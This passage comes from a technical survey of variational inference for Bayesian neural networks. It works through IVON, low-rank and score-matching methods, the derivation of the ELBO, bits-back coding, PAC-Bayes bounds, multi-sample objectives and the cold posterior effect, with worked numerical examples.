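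Other optimizers estimate h from squared gradients. Averaging the squares of each example's gradient gives an estimate that is never negative, but standard software only returns the gradient averaged over the batch. In one test by Shen and colleagues, computing the individual gradients raised memory use from 363 to 645 megabytes and gave 92.4% accuracy, against 92.6% with IVON's estimator. Squaring the batch gradient, as Adam does, took no extra memory but reduced accuracy to 88.8%.

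IVON's running time is close to Adam's. Training a small image network took 0.38 hours with either. Training GPT-2 took 18.5 hours with IVON and 15.0 with Adam at 125 million weights, and 44.7 and 37.5 hours at 355 million. Shen and colleagues attribute the difference partly to code they had not fully optimized. They also found that IVON works poorly with batch normalization, a common type of layer that rescales its inputs using the averages of the current batch.

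### Low-rank weights and score matching

Toure and Stephens (2026) change the form of Q by replacing each m × n weight matrix with a product ABᵀ, where A is m × r and B is n × r. The entries of A and B have independent normal distributions, which are trained with the same reparameterization trick. For a layer with 1,000 inputs and 1,000 outputs, a mean-field Gaussian over the weights needs 2 million parameters, while this method needs 64,000 when r = 16.

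The weights themselves are no longer independent, because each entry of A affects a whole row of the weight matrix. This allows some of the correlations that a mean-field Gaussian lacks, though only those that come from shared factors. Every drawn matrix has rank at most r, so the method cannot represent a layer that needs a higher rank.

For a small transformer that classifies film reviews, the low-rank version had 1.5 million parameters, against 19.8 million for Bayes by Backprop on the full matrices and 9.9 million for an ordinary network. Its accuracy was 80.6%, compared with 75.2% for the full matrices and 81.2% for the ordinary network. Training took 8.2 minutes instead of 23.1 for the full matrices, but in a benchmark under matched conditions the time per pass through the data differed by only 9%. Memory use fell by half, which is a more dependable saving. On a smaller network that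 predicts deaths in intensive care, the two versions ranked patients equally well, but the full-rank version had the lower log loss, 0.401 against 0.433.

Kim (2026), in *Large-scale Score-based Variational Posterior Inference for Bayesian Deep Neural Networks*, trains Q without the reparameterization trick by matching its score to that of the Bayesian posterior. The score of a distribution is the derivative of its log density with respect to the weights. A Gaussian Q has the score (μ − w)/σ², and ordinary backpropagation gives the posterior's score. Training draws some weights, computes the posterior's score there and adjusts μ and σ until the two scores agree as closely as possible. A penalty keeps the new score near that of the previous Q. The draws stay fixed during the adjustment, so no gradient needs to pass through them.

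In the one-weight model with 100 examples, the posterior's score is 100 − 101w. The score is 59.6 at the draw w = 0.4 and 140.4 at w = −0.4, and only one Gaussian has a score that passes through both points, with 1/σ² = 101 and μ/σ² = 100. Without the penalty, two draws are therefore enough to find the exact answer, μ = 0.990 and σ = 0.0995, whereas the mirrored pair of gradients from the same two weights gave only a rough direction for σ. This exact recovery does not carry over to a real network, because its posterior is not Gaussian and its scores come from small batches. Kim's convergence proof assumes a family of distributions flexible enough to match the posterior's score, which Kim acknowledges may not hold for practical families.

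Kim fine-tuned pretrained image networks with 43 million and 305 million weights on four datasets. Score matching gave a lower test error than the reparameterization trick in all eight comparisons, by between 0.02 and 1.2 percentage points, though several of these differences are smaller than the variation between runs. Kim also varied the number of draws per iteration on an artificial target with five peaks. The method needed 946 iterations to come close to the target with one draw, 96 with five and 81 with twenty. If each draw takes one gradient evaluation, five draws required the fewest evaluations in total, at 480.

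### Cost and the starting spread

A mean-field Gaussian has twice as many parameters as an ordinary network, so Adam stores six numbers per weight instead of three: μ, ρ and two running averages for each. IVON stores three, because it computes σ from h. Training time depends on the implementation. Kim measured a training step with the reparameterization trick at 1.95 times the ordinary step for the smaller image network and 1.48 times for the larger one. Memory use for the larger network more than tripled, from 2.09 to 6.85 gigabytes. Score matching used only 2.30 gigabytes but was slower, at 2.1 times the ordinary step. Sampling weights does not have to triple memory use, since IVON used only 6% to 17% more than AdamW on GPT-2.

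Pérez-Ortiz and colleagues tried seven initial standard deviations between 0.005 and 0.1, and found that large values made training unstable while small ones kept it from exploring the space of weights.

The instability comes from adding up many small errors. An MNIST image has 784 pixels, and each first-layer unit sums 784 products of a pixel and a weight. Pérez-Ortiz and colleagues draw the initial means with a standard deviation of about 1/28, so if the pixels have an average square of 1, the unit's output has a standard deviation of about 1. Weight noise with σ = 0.1 adds an error with a standard deviation of 0.1 × 28 = 2.8, nearly three times that of the output. With σ = 0.005, the error's standard deviation is 0.14.

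A small initial σ has the opposite problem, because σ then hardly moves. For small σ, the factor 1/(1 + exp(−ρ)) is approximately σ. It enters twice, once in the gradient for ρ and again when the change in ρ turns into a change in σ. Plain gradient descent therefore changes σ by about σ² times the learning rate times the gradient with respect to σ. For the same gradient, this change is 400 times smaller at σ = 0.005 than at σ = 0.1, so a network that starts with a narrow Q may finish with almost the same Q. Adam weakens this effect because it rescales the gradient for ρ.

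IVON also requires choosing an initial σ, and the initial curvature h_0 sets it to 1/√(λ(h_0 + δ)). Shen and colleagues recommend values of h_0 between 0.01 and 1. For ImageNet, with λ equal to its 1.2 million images and negligible weight decay δ, these give initial standard deviations from 0.009 down to 0.0009. Too small an h_0 can destabilize training, and too large a value can reduce the quality of the result.

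## The Bayesian reading: posterior, variational objective and what it optimizes

The KL penalty in the training objective is useful in practice because the standard deviations of Q would usually shrink towards zero without it. With log loss and a KL weight of η = 1, the objective also has a Bayesian justification, because minimizing it finds the distribution in the chosen family that is closest, in KL divergence, to the Bayesian posterior over the weights.

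### Bayes' rule for weights

A Bayesian neural network consists of an architecture, a prior Q0 over its weights and the posterior that Bayes' rule derives from the training data. The likelihood P(S|w) is the probability that the network with weights w gives to all the training labels. If the labels are independent given the inputs, it is a product with one factor per example, and because the log loss is minus the logarithm of each factor,

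P(S|w) = p(y_1|x_1, w) × … × p(y_n|x_n, w) = exp(−n L̂_S(w)).

Bayes' rule then gives the posterior

P(w|S) = Q0(w) P(S|w) / P(S), where P(S) = ∫ P(S|w) Q0(w) dw.

The denominator P(S), called the evidence or marginal likelihood, is the probability of the training labels when the weights are drawn from the prior. A Bayesian predicts by averaging the networks' output probabilities over the posterior.

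Suppose a model ignores its input and has one weight with three possible settings, which make it answer "yes" with probability 0.2, 0.5 or 0.8. The prior gives each setting a probability of one third, and the training labels are three "yes" and one "no".

| Probability of "yes" | Prior | Likelihood | Prior × likelihood | Posterior |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 0.2 | 0.333 | 0.0064 | 0.0021 | 0.037 |
| 0.5 | 0.333 | 0.0625 | 0.0208 | 0.365 |
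| 0.8 | 0.333 | 0.1024 | 0.0341 | 0.598 |
| Sum | 1 | | 0.0571 | 1 |

The evidence is 0.0571. The averaged prediction for the next label is 0.2 × 0.037 + 0.5 × 0.365 + 0.8 × 0.598 = 0.668.

For a real network, the sum becomes an intractable integral. Hinton and van Camp considered random sampling from the posterior the closest practical substitute for the exact calculation. Variational inference instead approximates the posterior with a simple distribution.

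### Deriving the objective

The derivation starts from the KL divergence between Q and the posterior:

KL(Q||P(·|S)) = E_{w∼Q}[log Q(w) − log P(w|S)].

Bayes' rule replaces log P(w|S) with log Q0(w) + log P(S|w) − log P(S). Grouping the terms gives

KL(Q||P(·|S)) = E_{w∼Q}[log Q(w) − log Q0(w)] − E_{w∼Q}[log P(S|w)] + log P(S).

The first expectation is KL(Q||Q0). The second, with its minus sign, is n L̂_S(Q), the expected log loss summed over the training set. The evidence contains neither w nor Q, so it passes through the expectation unchanged. Rearranged,

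n L̂_S(Q) + KL(Q||Q0) = −log P(S) + KL(Q||P(·|S)).

We can estimate the left side without knowing the evidence. Since log P(S) is the same for every Q, the Q that minimizes the left side also minimizes the divergence from the posterior. Dividing the left side by n gives the training objective of the previous section with η = 1.

Three choices of Q for the small model illustrate the identity, up to rounding.

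| Q | n L̂_S(Q) | KL(Q\|\|Q0) | Objective | KL from the posterior |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| The prior | 3.368 | 0 | 3.368 | 0.505 |
| All probability on 0.8 | 2.279 | 1.099 | 3.377 | 0.515 |
| The posterior | 2.563 | 0.300 | 2.863 | 0 |

The last two columns differ by 2.863 in every row, which is −log 0.0571. The objective cannot fall below this value. Most papers instead maximize its negative, called the evidence lower bound (ELBO). *Bayesian Model Selection, the Marginal Likelihood, and Generalization* (2022) points out that the bound equals the log evidence when Q is the exact posterior.

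A mean-field Gaussian usually cannot equal the posterior, and KL(Q||P(·|S)) heavily penalizes a Q that puts probability where the posterior has almost none, so Q tends to be too narrow. For example, if the posterior of two weights is Gaussian with a correlation of −0.99, like the diagonal strip in the first section, the best mean-field Gaussian has standard deviations √(1 − 0.99²) = 0.14 times those of the posterior. *Predictive variational inference* (Lai, Linero and Yao, 2024) also describes standard variational inference as typically underestimating uncertainty.

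### The objective as the length of a message

Hinton and van Camp arrived at the same objective without aiming for a posterior. They started from the minimum description length principle, which prefers the model that gives the shortest total description of the model and of the data's deviations from it. Imagine a sender who knows the inputs and the labels, and a receiver who knows only the inputs. The sender transmits the weights of a trained network, then whatever the receiver needs to correct its predictions. A label to which the network gives probability p takes −log p nats to send, so the corrections cost n L̂_S(w). (A nat is 1.44 bits.)

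A weight is a real number, and sending it to within a small tolerance t takes −log t − log Q0(w) nats in a code based on the prior. This length grows without limit as t shrinks. But any draw from Q will do, and the sender can use a string of random bits to choose it. Once the receiver has the labels, it can run the same training algorithm, recover Q and work out which random bits led to this value. Those bits could carry another message, so we subtract their length, −log t − log Q(w) nats. The tolerance cancels, and the average net code length for the weights is E[log(Q(w)/Q0(w))], which is KL(Q||Q0). Honkela and Valpola (2004), in *Variational Learning and Bits-Back Coding*, trace the idea to Wallace in 1990.

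In the small model, naming one of three equally likely settings takes 1.099 nats. Choosing the setting from the posterior uses 0.798 nats of random bits, which the receiver recovers, so the net length is 0.300 nats. The labels take another 2.563 nats on average. The total is 2.863 nats, or 4.13 bits, slightly more than the four bits needed to send four yes-or-no labels without a model. With only four examples, the model shortens the labels by less than the 0.300 nats needed to describe the setting.

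This accounting can also favor a useless network. Hinton and van Camp predicted the effectiveness of peptide molecules with a network of 521 weights and only 105 training cases. They measured squared error on 420 test cases relative to always guessing the mean. Without a penalty on the weights, the relative error was 0.967. With noisy weights and the description-length penalty, it was 0.286 for the best of five runs, against 0.317 for carefully tuned weight decay. However, the total description was shortest when all the weights except the output bias were equal and negative. That solution had a relative error of about 1.0, no better than guessing the mean, and they called it "a serious embarrassment" for the principle or for their method. They avoided it by starting with 5% of the weight penalty and raising the penalty gradually.

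### Distributions that approximate no posterior

Every Bayesian neural network has a distribution over its weights, but a network with such a distribution need not be Bayesian. As discussed for PAC-Bayes theory in the first section, a distribution Q that comes from a non-Bayesian loss or procedure may have no true posterior to approximate.

Even so, an objective of the form "expected loss plus KL" has an exact minimizer for any loss if Q is unrestricted. Wang and Yang (2026), in *PAC-Bayes Bounds for Gibbs Posteriors via Singular Learning Theory*, call it the Gibbs posterior and define it as

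Q_ω(w) ∝ Q0(w) exp(−ω n L̂_S(w)).

The Gibbs posterior minimizes L̂_S(Q) + KL(Q||Q0)/(ωn), so its learning rate ω is 1/η. The derivation above proves this if exp(−ω n L̂_S(w)) replaces the likelihood. *Training Binary Neural Networks using the Bayesian Learning Rule* (2020) distinguishes the same cases. The objective needs no probabilistic model. When the loss is a negative log likelihood, the minimizer is the Bayesian posterior. If Q must also belong to a restricted family, minimizing the objective is variational inference.

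With a loss other than the negative log-likelihood, we have to choose how much each example counts as evidence. In the small model, the setting 0.8 always predicts "yes" and makes one error on the four training labels, while the setting 0.2 always predicts "no" and makes three. With zero-one loss and ω = 1, the Gibbs posterior favors the first setting by a factor of e² = 7.4. Doubling ω raises the factor to 55, and the zero-one loss does not determine which value of ω is right. The Bayesian posterior favors the first setting by a factor of 0.1024/0.0064 = 16, and this requires no choice of ω because the likelihood's values are probabilities, which fixes their scale.

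Pérez-Ortiz and colleagues train their networks with objectives that depart from Bayes' rule. Their bounds require a loss between 0 and 1, so they set a minimum on the predicted probabilities and divide the log loss by its largest possible value, about 11.5. Minimizing this loss with η = 1 would give a Gibbs posterior in which each example counts about one eleventh as much as Bayes' rule prescribes. Their objectives also combine the loss and the KL divergence in ways other than simple addition.

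### A generalization bound that Bayes' rule minimizes

PAC-Bayes theory provides a second route to the Bayesian posterior. *PAC-Bayesian Theory Meets Bayesian Inference* (Germain, Bach and colleagues, 2016) starts from a bound by Catoni on the expected population loss L(Q). For a fixed range of the loss, this bound depends on Q only through n L̂_S(Q) + KL(Q||Q0), and it increases with that sum. With log loss, the sum is the variational objective, so the Bayesian posterior is the distribution that minimizes the bound.

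The minimum of the sum is −log P(S), so choosing the architecture or prior with the highest evidence, as Bayesians often do, is the same as choosing the one with the lowest bound. This justifies the practice even for someone who doesn't believe the prior, as long as the examples are independent draws from one distribution and the prior does not depend on them.

The bound that the Bayesian posterior minimizes is loose. Log loss is unbounded, so Germain and colleagues first restrict the prior to weights whose loss stays within a fixed range. For example, if every network gives every label a probability of at least 0.01, the loss lies between 0 and 4.6. With an expected training loss of 0.1, the bound then tends to 0.44 as the dataset grows, so it does not converge to the true loss. Another bound with the same minimizer also contains a constant that does not vanish, as *Improved PAC-Bayesian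 Bounds for Linear Regression* (2019) also notes. Germain and colleagues give a version that does converge, but it weights the data by √n instead of n, so its minimizer is a Gibbs posterior that stays closer to the prior than the Bayesian posterior does.

They also extended their result to some unbounded losses to cover linear regression. Morningstar and colleagues later found errors in the proofs and gave a corrected version under a different assumption.

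### A loss for one draw, a prediction from many

The variational objective contains the expected log loss L̂_S(Q), which is the loss of the randomized predictor. Bayesian prediction uses the averaged predictor, whose log loss is never higher, by Jensen's inequality. Training therefore minimizes an upper bound on the averaged predictor's log loss, and the Q with the lowest bound need not be the best Q for averaging.

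Masegosa analyzes what happens as the dataset grows. The KL term is divided by n, so it shrinks toward zero and the objective approaches L(Q), which is lowest when Q puts all its probability on the single best weight setting. Under standard conditions, the Bayesian posterior and its variational approximation both concentrate on that setting. If no setting reproduces the true distribution of the data, averaging over several settings may predict better, but Q still narrows as data is added.

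In an example from Lai and colleagues, the model is a normal distribution with unknown mean θ and standard deviation 1, but the data come from a normal distribution with mean 0 and standard deviation 2. With a flat prior, the Bayesian posterior after n observations is normal around their average, with standard deviation 1/√n. As n grows, the posterior narrows to a point at zero, and the standard deviation of the predictions approaches 1, half the true value. If θ instead follows a normal distribution with mean 0 and standard deviation √3, the averaged prediction has variance 3 + 1 = 4 and matches the data distribution exactly.

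| Distribution of θ | Expected loss of a single draw | Loss of the average |
|---|---|---|
| All probability at 0 | 2.919 | 2.919 |
| Normal, standard deviation √3 | 4.419 | 2.112 |

The training objective uses the middle column, where the point is better by 1.5 nats per observation, but the point is 0.807 nats worse for the averaged prediction.

Lai and colleagues instead train Q on the loss of the averaged prediction. If Q stays spread out even with large amounts of data, they take this as a sign that the model is wrong. On images of a molecule whose bond angle varies from copy to copy, the Bayesian posterior collapsed to a single angle, while their method recovered the distribution of angles.

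The argument is weaker for classifiers. An average of class probabilities is itself a set of class probabilities, so a sufficiently flexible network could output it directly. If one weight setting can do this for all inputs, no average predicts better than the best single network. Masegosa's limit also assumes that the data outweigh the prior, which is far from obvious for a network with more weights than examples.

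Masegosa's remedy subtracts from the objective a term for how much the predictions vary across Q. Small networks trained this way had a lower test log loss than those trained with the standard variational method, both when predicting the lower half of an image from the upper half and when classifying Fashion-MNIST images. On CIFAR-10 classification, none of the variational methods beat a single network with weight decay.

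### Training on the average

The multi-sample objective of Morningstar and colleagues, which they call PAC^m, draws m networks for each evaluation and averages their probabilities before taking the logarithm:

−(1/n) Σ_i E[ log( (1/m) Σ_j p(y_i|x_i, w_j) ) ] + KL(Q||Q0)/(βn).

With m = 1 and β = 1, this is the standard variational objective. As m grows, the first term falls towards the training loss of the averaged predictor, as in the section on Monte Carlo averaging. The change takes one line of code, which computes the logarithm of the average instead of the average of the logarithms. Morningstar and colleagues also prove a PAC-Bayes bound for each m.

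The gradient shows why this allows Q to stay wide. With m draws, the standard objective gives each draw's log-likelihood gradient a weight of 1/m, while the multi-sample objective weights draw j in proportion to p(y_i|x_i, w_j). If two networks give the correct label probabilities of 0.9 and 0.1, their weights are 90% and 10%, so training does little to make the second network fit this example, and it can fit others instead.

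Multi-sample training can greatly improve predictions when the model is badly wrong. Morningstar and colleagues fitted a normal distribution with standard deviation 1 to five observations from a mixture of two well-separated, wider normal distributions. The KL divergence between the true distribution and the predictions was 9.6 bits with standard Bayesian inference and 0.38 bits with multi-sample training. They then trained three-layer networks on 10,000 points from regression problems where the model's assumptions about the noise were wrong. The table gives the KL divergence between the true distribution and these networks' predictions.

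| Regression problem | Standard objective | Masegosa's objective | Multi-sample objective |
|---|---|---|---|
| Noise larger than assumed | 46.2 | 2.2 | 0.2 |
| Noise that varies with the input | 20.33 | 1.16 | 0.03 |
| Two separate groups of outputs | 14.21 | 11.57 | 0.15 |

In the last problem, a Q with a single peak learned predictions with two peaks. Giving Q several peaks hardly improved the results of the standard objective, which still had a divergence of 14.19. The obstacle was therefore the loss rather than the shape of Q. All the objectives did well when the assumed output distribution was correct.

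Morningstar and colleagues also trained networks to fill in the lower half of an image, treating pixels as independent even though they are not. Networks trained with the multi-sample objective predicted better as m grew, but the gains leveled off or reversed as m approached the batch size. In image classification, the multi-sample objective gave better predictions than the standard objective at the same KL divergence from the prior.

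Wei and Khardon (2022) argue in *On the Performance of Direct Loss Minimization for Bayesian Neural Networks* that comparing the standard and multi-sample objectives at equal KL divergence is unfair, because training with the two need not end at the same divergence. They trained two image networks on each of four datasets, using a mean-field Gaussian, five draws per step and η = 0.1. The multi-sample objective matched the standard one in a few cases and did worse in the rest, by amounts they consider significant.

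Wei and Khardon also found that standard training often reached a lower value of the multi-sample objective than training on that objective directly. To check whether direct training had stopped at a poor local minimum, they started it from the solution of standard training. In their main example, the multi-sample objective then fell slightly, but the test loss rose. They conclude that the multi-sample objective is hard to optimize for these networks and more prone to overfitting. Direct training had worked well for sparse Gaussian processes, which are much smaller probabilistic models.

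Later work has looked for a theory of such distributions. *Predictively Oriented Posteriors* (2025) scores the averaged prediction directly. The resulting distribution behaves much like a Gibbs posterior when the model is correct, and converges to the distribution with the best averaged prediction when the model is misspecified. Standard sampling algorithms cannot draw from this distribution, as *Gibbs representations of predictively oriented posteriors* (2026) explains.

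### Is Bayesian averaging optimal?

Defenders of Bayesian inference can reply that its failures come from the model. If the prior and likelihood are correct, meaning that w is drawn from the prior and the data are then generated from the likelihood given w, averaging predictions over the posterior gives the lowest expected log loss of any forecast. Lai and colleagues attribute this result to Aitchison in 1975. For any forecast r, the KL divergence from the true distribution to r, averaged over the posterior, equals a constant plus the KL divergence from the averaged prediction to r. The second term is zero when r is the averaged prediction, so no other forecast does better.

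In the small model, the averaged forecast of 0.668 for "yes" has an expected log loss of 0.635. Using only the most probable setting, 0.8, gives 0.683, and using the observed frequency, 0.75, gives 0.652. All three figures assume that the prior is right.

The normal example tests the reply with a correct and an incorrect likelihood. The table shows how much the expected log loss exceeds that of a perfect forecast for predictions from the best single θ (the average of the observations) and from the Bayesian average.

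| Observations | True standard deviation 1, single θ | Bayesian average | True standard deviation 2, single θ | Bayesian average |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 0.500 | 0.347 | 2.807 | 1.153 |
| 5 | 0.100 | 0.091 | 1.207 | 0.898 |
| 100 | 0.005 | 0.005 | 0.827 | 0.812 |
| No limit | 0 | 0 | 0.807 | 0.807 |

Bayesian averaging helps at every sample size, even when the model is wrong. Its advantage under a correct model is large with one observation and negligible with a hundred. A wrong model leaves both methods with an error of 0.807 nats that more data cannot remove.

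The favorable case for a neural network is few examples per weight, where the posterior stays wide. But this is also where the prior matters most, and the optimality result requires the prior to be correct too. People choose Gaussian priors over weights for convenience, and few would claim that these priors are correct for image classifiers. The success of Bayes by Backprop on MNIST depended on the prior, but this is only indirect evidence, because those networks used a mean-field approximation and the argument here concerns the exact posterior.

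## How strong the KL penalty should be

The variational derivation fixes the KL weight η at 1, but researchers often train with a smaller value. *How Good is the Bayes Posterior in Deep Neural Networks Really?* (Wenzel, Roth and colleagues, 2020) lists published values from 1/2 down to 1/100,000.

The one-weight model from the section on training shows what η does. For n examples with the loss ½(w − 1)² and a standard normal prior, the best Q has

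μ = n/(n + η) and σ² = η/(n + η).

With n = 100, lowering η from 1 to 0.1 moves the mean from 0.990 to 0.999, closer to the value that fits the data best, and reduces the standard deviation from 0.0995 to 0.032. Raising η to 10 gives a mean of 0.909 and a standard deviation of 0.30. Only the ratio n/η matters, so setting η = 0.1 has the same effect as using ten copies of every training example. As η approaches zero, the method becomes ordinary training.

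Pérez-Ortiz and colleagues describe each value of η as corresponding to a ball around the prior, with training minimizing the loss over distributions Q inside that ball. A smaller η means a larger ball.

### Tempering the likelihood or the whole posterior

With log loss and no restriction on the form of Q, the minimizer is proportional to

Q0(w) P(S|w)^(1/η).

This is the Gibbs posterior of the previous section. Wang and Yang call it the fractional posterior when the loss is log loss, and many papers call it a tempered posterior. The exponent applies to the likelihood, not to the prior.

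A cold posterior applies the exponent to both:

[Q0(w) P(S|w)]^(1/T), with a temperature T below 1.

Raising a Gaussian prior to the power 1/T multiplies its variance by T, so cooling also narrows the prior. Terminology varies, and Arbel and colleagues use "tempered" for this version too.

The difference also appears in the training objective. The KL penalty is E[log Q(w)] − E[log Q0(w)], where the first term rewards a wide Q and the second keeps Q where the prior is dense. The weight η scales both terms. Fitting Q to a cold posterior scales only the first by T, so Q narrows while the pull towards the prior keeps its full strength. With a single training example, the one-weight model gives:

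| | Mean | Standard deviation |
|---|---|---|
| Bayesian posterior | 0.50 | 0.71 |
| Tempered likelihood, η = 0.1 | 0.91 | 0.30 |
| Cold posterior, T = 0.1 | 0.50 | 0.22 |

With 100 examples the prior hardly matters, and the two versions nearly coincide.

### Sharper posteriors predict better

If the prior and the likelihood are correct and the computation is exact, T = 1 gives the best predictions on average. Wenzel and colleagues tested this on real data. Instead of fitting a Gaussian, they drew samples by simulating Langevin dynamics, which moves the weights down the gradient of the loss and adds random noise scaled by T. Over a long run, the weights visit each region roughly in proportion to its probability under the posterior at temperature T.

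On CIFAR-10, averaging the predictions of sampled 20-layer image networks at temperature T = 1 gave worse results than using one network from ordinary training. Accuracy and log loss improved considerably below T = 1/10, and the average still beat the single network at T = 0.0001. A classifier of film reviews did best with T between about 0.01 and 0.2. Researchers call this improvement below T = 1 the cold posterior effect.

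The result is awkward for Bayesians because T = 0.01 amounts to counting every example a hundred times. Wenzel and colleagues knew of no published work in which Bayesian deep learning performed well at T = 1. In some earlier papers, T was below 1 by accident. In one, a programming mistake set T to 1/√n, or about 0.0045 for n = 50,000 images.

Wenzel and colleagues checked their sampler on artificial data generated by small networks with weights drawn from the prior, so the model was correct by construction. On this data, T = 1 was best both for their sampler and for a more exact one. This makes a faulty sampler an unlikely cause, at least for small networks, and leaves the mismatch between the model and real data as the main candidate.

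### Competing explanations

Image classifiers usually train with data augmentation, which means they see randomly flipped and shifted copies of each picture. The copies carry extra information, but the standard likelihood still counts each picture once. In *What Are Bayesian Neural Network Posteriors Really Like?* (2021), Izmailov, Vikram and colleagues attribute most of the cold posterior effect to data augmentation. They sampled with Hamiltonian Monte Carlo, which computes the gradient on the whole training set at every step and required many specialized processors. In their long runs, cold posteriors were unnecessary for near-optimal predictions and sometimes made them worse.

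Augmentation cannot be the whole explanation. Arbel and colleagues note that for some models the effect remains after the likelihood accounts for augmentation. Image flipping also cannot explain the result on film reviews, which are text.

**Poor priors.** Independent Gaussian priors on the weights may favor implausible functions. Fortuin and colleagues, as cited by Arbel and colleagues, reduced the effect by using heavy-tailed priors, which allow occasional large weights.

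Aitchison points out that the curators of benchmark datasets remove ambiguous examples, so the remaining labels contain less noise than the likelihood assumes. Suppose a dataset keeps only pictures that three annotators label identically. If the model gives the label probability p, three independent annotators all choose it with probability p³, so the log-likelihood is 3 log p. Each picture then provides the evidence of three labels, which corresponds to η = 1/3 if we ignore the discarded pictures. Kapoor and colleagues changed the likelihood so that it could express how noisy the labels are. According to Arbel and colleagues, this removed only part of the effect.

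*On Cold Posteriors of Probabilistic Neural Networks* (2024) argues that a wrong prior or likelihood produces the cold posterior effect only if the Bayesian posterior underfits, meaning that it fits even the training data poorly. The thesis also argues that tempering is Bayesian, because a tempered posterior is the ordinary posterior for a different likelihood and prior. For example, T = 0.5 squares the class probabilities, so 0.8 and 0.2 become 0.64 and 0.04, or 0.94 and 0.06 after rescaling. The rescaled probabilities define a likelihood for less noisy labels. The factor left over from rescaling depends on the weights and the inputs and can go into the prior. On this view, tuning T is a way to search for a better model.

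Pitas and Arbel reach a similar conclusion from generalization bounds. Minimizing the variational objective minimizes a PAC-Bayes bound, but that bound is not necessarily the tightest one on the error rate, and some of the tightest bounds include their own temperature.

### Why mean-field Gaussians underfit

A mean-field Gaussian can benefit from cooling even if the prior and likelihood are correct and there is no augmentation. Odgers, Riegler and colleagues (2026) prove this for linear regression in *Gaussian Mean Field Variational Inference can Overestimate Predictive Variance*. The mean-field Q is too narrow over the weights, as the previous section showed, but its predictions can still vary too much. For example, if the data determine only the sum w_1 + w_2, errors in the two weights cancel under the exact posterior, but under a mean-field Q they are independent and need not cancel.

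Suppose a linear model has P weights with standard normal priors, and all training inputs point in one direction, with every coordinate equal. Suppose also that the data provide 100 times as much information about that direction as the prior. A mean-field Gaussian has to spread this information over all P weights, so each weight's precision (the inverse of its variance) rises only from 1 to 1 + 100/P. The table gives the variance of the prediction for inputs of length 1, and the temperature at which the mean-field variance matches the exact one.

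| | P = 2 | P = 1,024 |
|---|---|---|
| Exact variance, input like the training data | 0.0099 | 0.0099 |
| Exact variance, input at right angles to the data | 1 | 1 |
| Mean-field variance, either input | 0.020 | 0.91 |
| Matching T, input like the training data | 0.50 | 0.011 |
| Matching T, input at right angles | 51 | 1.1 |

With 1,024 weights, the mean-field predictions are almost as uncertain as before training, even though the data determine the answer well. Odgers and colleagues prove that, averaged over the training inputs, the mean-field variance is never below the exact variance. To correct this, they prefer cooling to tempering because cooling does not change the mean of Q, which is already correct here. No single temperature works for every input. On real regression datasets, the best match to the exact predictions needed T below 1 for familiar inputs and often above 1 for unfamiliar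 ones.

Their evidence for neural networks is preliminary. They used IVON to train two networks, one with 16 units per layer and one with 512, on points from a sine curve. Both means fitted the data reasonably well, but the wider network's predictions were much more uncertain.

*Wide Mean-Field Bayesian Neural Networks Ignore the Data* (Coker, Bruinsma and colleagues, 2022) proves a stronger result for very wide networks. As the width M grows, the predictions of the best mean-field Q approach those of the prior, while the exact posterior still fits the data. The theorem applies to fully connected networks with standard normal priors, division by √M after each hidden layer, Gaussian noise of fixed size on the labels, a fixed dataset and an odd activation function such as tanh. A constant added to the output can still learn the average label.

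The proof has three steps.

1. An odd function averages to zero over symmetric noise. To move the average prediction away from zero, training must therefore shift the means of the weights both before and after the hidden layer. Each shift adds to the KL divergence, and the division by √M weakens its effect. With one hidden layer and inputs whose coordinates have an average square of 1, moving the average prediction by 1 takes at least 1.5√(M/2) nats. That is 106 nats for 10,000 units and 1,061 for a million.
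2. The best Q must score at least as well as the prior, which has no KL penalty. Its KL divergence therefore cannot exceed the improvement in the total log loss, and for a fixed dataset this improvement has a limit that doesn't depend on the width. By the first step, the average prediction then moves by at most a constant divided by √M.
3. With Gaussian noise, the log loss depends only on the mean and variance of the predictions. Both approach the prior's values, so the improvement shrinks to zero and the KL divergence shrinks with it.

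In one experiment with two training points, labeled −1 and +1, the average prediction of networks with more than about 1,000 units was within about 0.01 of the prior's. On two small real datasets, the error of tanh networks also rose with width.

These conditions exclude most networks in use. ReLU is not odd, and Coker and colleagues construct a dataset on which a ReLU network does not return to the prior. On their other datasets, however, ReLU networks fitted worse as they got wider. The theorem's bounds are also too loose for networks of ordinary width. If the dataset grows as well, the proof for one hidden layer requires the width to grow faster than n², which is 3.6 billion for the 60,000 images of MNIST. For classification, Coker and colleagues prove only that the mean and variance of the scores return to the prior's.

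A smaller η only increases the width at which the prior dominates. Tempering a Gaussian likelihood gives another Gaussian likelihood with less noise, so the theorem still holds for every fixed η.

*Prior Choice and the Cold Posterior Effect in Practical Bayesian Neural Networks* (Cheng, Odgers and Fortuin, 2026) compares the influence of the prior with the influence of the method for finding Q. The experiments used MNIST, Fashion-MNIST and CIFAR-10 without augmentation, four families of priors, and temperatures from 1 down to one ten-millionth. Within each method, the accuracy curves for the four priors nearly overlapped, although some of the priors had much heavier tails than others. The earlier benefit of heavy-tailed priors was found in experiments with sampling methods, so it may not carry over to approximations that need less computation.

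The method mattered much more. Bayes by Backprop and IVON, which both fit mean-field Gaussians, showed a pronounced cold posterior effect and were the weakest methods even at their best temperatures. Particle methods, which train a small group of networks together and push them to differ, depended less on temperature and often matched or beat ordinary training. Cheng and colleagues had a limited tuning budget and chose settings by validation accuracy, so other settings might narrow the gap. They also kept each prior's width fixed, and the width may matter more than the family.

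These experiments used no data augmentation, and the choice of prior family made little difference, so the mean-field approximation is the most likely cause of the cold posterior effect in them. It cannot explain the results of Wenzel and colleagues, who did not use a mean-field Q. The effect probably has several causes, whose contributions depend on the method and the data.

### The price of a weaker penalty

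Pérez-Ortiz and colleagues found that the KL term tends to dominate training and keeps Q close to the prior. In one experiment they cut the penalty by a factor of at least a thousand. The table shows results for a convolutional network trained on MNIST with their quadratic objective and a random prior.

| | Full penalty | Greatly reduced penalty |
|---|---|---|
| KL divergence divided by n | .1039 | .2174 |
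| Training error, randomized predictor | .0535 | .0330 |
| Test error, randomized predictor | .0513 | .0305 |
| Test error, mean-weight predictor | .0257 | .0193 |
| Risk certificate | .2165 | .2824 |

The randomized predictor made 41% fewer test errors, but its certificate, the guaranteed error rate, rose by 6.6 percentage points. The certificate always includes the full KL divergence, whatever weight it had in training, and the divergence had doubled. With a prior learned from data, the test error fell only from .0104 to .0101, while the certificate rose from .0155 to .0296.

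The best choice of η therefore depends on whether one wants a low test error or a good certificate. For the variational objective, Pérez-Ortiz and colleagues tried weights from 0.00001 to 0.1 and kept the one with the best certificate, which was 0.1 every time. With a random prior, this gave a test error of .0154 and a certificate of .3645. The greatly reduced penalty gave a lower test error, .0107, but a worse certificate, .4974.

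### Correcting the direction of the gradient

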